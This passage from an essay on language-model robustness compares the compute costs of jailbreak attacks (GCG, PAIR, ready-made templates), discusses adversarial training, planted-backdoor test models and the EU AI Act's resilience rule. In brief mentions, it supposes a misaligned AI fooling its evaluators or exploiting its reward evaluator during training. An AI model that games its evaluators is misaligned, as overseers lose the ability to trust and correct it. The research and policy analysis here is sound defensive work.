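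That exponent may be too low. The smaller models went through more rounds of training, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have made them seem unusually hard to defend. Among the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval was −0.37 to 0.87. The calculation also holds the attack's strength fixed, so it leaves out attackers who use more resources as models grow.

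#### Larger models and cheap attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attackers used against Qwen2.5 chat models. The table shows the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack had used by the time it succeeded on half the harmful requests.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, an automated search that needs the model's internal numbers | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
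| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

The computing needed for the most demanding attack rose twentyfold, but the computing needed to use templates rose only 2.8 times, so a sensible attacker would choose the templates. Much of the twentyfold increase comes from running the target, since each query to a model 14 times larger takes about 14 times as much computing. Someone who attacks a company's chatbot over the internet doesn't pay for that computing directly.

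More training didn't always help either. One 8-billion-parameter model was hardest to attack after the first stage of training on good answers, and became easier to attack after later stages meant to improve it.

#### What this means for "solved by default"

These results give some support to the hope that the gap will close. But the clearest gains came from adversarially trained models, so the results don't support the idea that robustness will arrive without anyone working on it. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training took such a small share of the computing that the extra computing wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

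The bigger obstacle is attacks that the training didn't cover. Larger models kept most of their protection when Howe and colleagues moved the hostile text slightly, but no model reliably did when they moved it to the other end of the message. Canale also found that after training against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger one, however much the defender had spent. The experiments used classifiers far smaller than today's leading models, so applying the trend to those models is a large extrapolation.

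The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak each other in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is good news for a leading model whose attackers have only weaker ones, but worrying for helper systems, which may have to check a main system more capable than themselves.

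A trend that favours defenders may also fail to protect anyone. If the computing needed for an attack doubles every year while the computing that attackers can afford triples, attacks become more affordable every year. Scaling research can show whether attacks are starting to need more computing, but someone also has to estimate how much attackers can afford.

### Better objectives for research

Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the slow progress on the goals researchers chose. In the decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, many tried to improve benchmark scores without testing their defences rigorously. Other researchers later got past more than 50 of these defences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. The failed defences gave later researchers little to build on.

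They fear that language-model research will repeat this, with fewer people to catch the mistakes because attacking a large model takes more time and money. Some benchmarks also confuse how a model behaves under attack with what its developers wanted. For example, they count it as a robustness failure when a model reproduces copyrighted text, though the model may do so in normal use because its developers never tried to prevent it.

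They propose splitting the problem into measurable parts. One test might check only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a simple program can detect. Another could use a model that reveals a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know in advance that a successful attack exists, and everyone could agree on whether the attacker got the key. They also want academics to focus on open models, shared leaderboards and defences whose workings are public, and they ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available for research.

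The hidden-key test could make failed attacks much better evidence that a model has no hole. Suppose a search finds 60% of the holes that researchers plant, and there is a 50% chance that a new model has a hole. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 29%. If a search that finds 95% of planted holes finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. But real holes may be harder to find than planted ones, so these figures are probably too optimistic.

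Schwinn and colleagues accept that simple tests may draw attention away from real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small changes to pixels still failed when someone changed the colours or added a sticker. People have also broken leading language models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose narrow tests in addition to realistic ones. That seems sensible, because a narrow test can show whether a method improves but not whether the whole system is safe to use, which only a realistic test can show.

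### A legal standard in the EU

The European Union's AI Act contains a definition that companies will have to follow for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems "shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

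This wording avoids VojtaKovarik's objection better than Gleave's does. It requires a system to be resilient *against attempts*, so a company can't satisfy the rule just because nobody has attacked yet. The objection may still partly apply, since a company could argue that the "relevant circumstances" make weak protection appropriate where attacks are rare. "Third parties" also suggests outsiders, so on a plain reading the rule doesn't cover a main system that exploits its own evaluator during training.

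The same article allows companies to make systems robust through backups and fail-safe plans, which are forms of fault tolerance.

#### Is the standard impossible to meet?

The University of Edinburgh's 2025 article *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that the Act has set an "impossibly high bar" if one takes "resilient" at face value. It cites the many successful attacks and some emerging mathematical theory. If "resilient" means that no attack exists, the criticism is fair, since hardly any useful AI system could comply.

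Lawyers and researchers who explain the Act read it less strictly. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in the obligation. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, says that the strength of a system's protections should be assessed in context and that measures should be proportionate to the system's overall risk. On that reading, the standard is closer to "no attack is affordable", with stronger protection where more is at stake.

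The requirement is therefore more unclear than impossible to meet. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. The sentence on resilience also doesn't specify how much money, skill or access to assume attackers have, so a company that hires testers for a week and one that hires them for a year could both claim to comply. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so companies have good reason to want the requirement clarified.

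They have some time to get one. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed them. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery have until August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay partly to late standards and guidance. The Commission had proposed linking the deadlines to the standards, but the final version has fixed dates, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The rules may therefore start to apply before anyone has agreed on what resilience requires.

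### How much depends on the choice of definition

There are good reasons to think the choice of definition hardly matters in practice. Making a model harder to fool also makes some attacks not worth the effort, so fewer happen. Limiting refunds to $50 reduces both the harm from an attack and the attacker's reason to try. Researchers with different definitions would probably recommend similar first steps for a badly protected system. Gleave also thinks that solving one difficult case, such as building reward models that training can't exploit, might well solve many others. If he is right, funders could back good work on any hard case without first agreeing on a definition.

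But the definitions lead to different choices when a funder has to choose between projects. Suppose a company faces 100 attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. It can afford one of three projects. The first halves the chance that an attack succeeds. The second pays for investigations and lawsuits that deter 90% of attackers. The third limits the damage from any one attack to $100,000. The last column of the table adds 1,000 attacks a year by people who don't fear punishment.

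| Project | Expected yearly loss now | Expected yearly loss with the new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $110 million |
| Make attacks less likely to succeed | $5 million | $55 million |
| Deter attackers | $1 million | $101 million |
| Limit the damage | $1 million | $11 million |

Deterrence is five times better than a stronger model if the company only wants to avoid being exploited under present conditions, but the stronger model is almost twice as good if the protection must still work when the attackers change. Limiting the damage does well in both columns, which supports Gleave's ranking, but only where a reliable limit is possible. Nobody knows how to reliably limit the damage from a misaligned AI that has already fooled its evaluators.

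The definition also affects whether researchers should publish the flaws they find. Those who care only that no attack happens may prefer secrecy, because a published flaw attracts attackers. But finding out how much effort an attack takes requires other people to test the defence with full knowledge of how it works, as Schwinn and colleagues recommend.

The choice of definition also determines when the work is finished. Under "no attack happens", a company with few incidents could reasonably cut its research budget. Under "no attack is affordable", it would have to keep paying testers, because a year with few incidents doesn't show how much an attack would cost.

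The choice of definition matters most for evaluators used in training, because nobody can deter a training process. A funder who spent everything on deterring outsiders might sharply reduce attacks on chatbots but make no progress on the problem that worries Gleave most.
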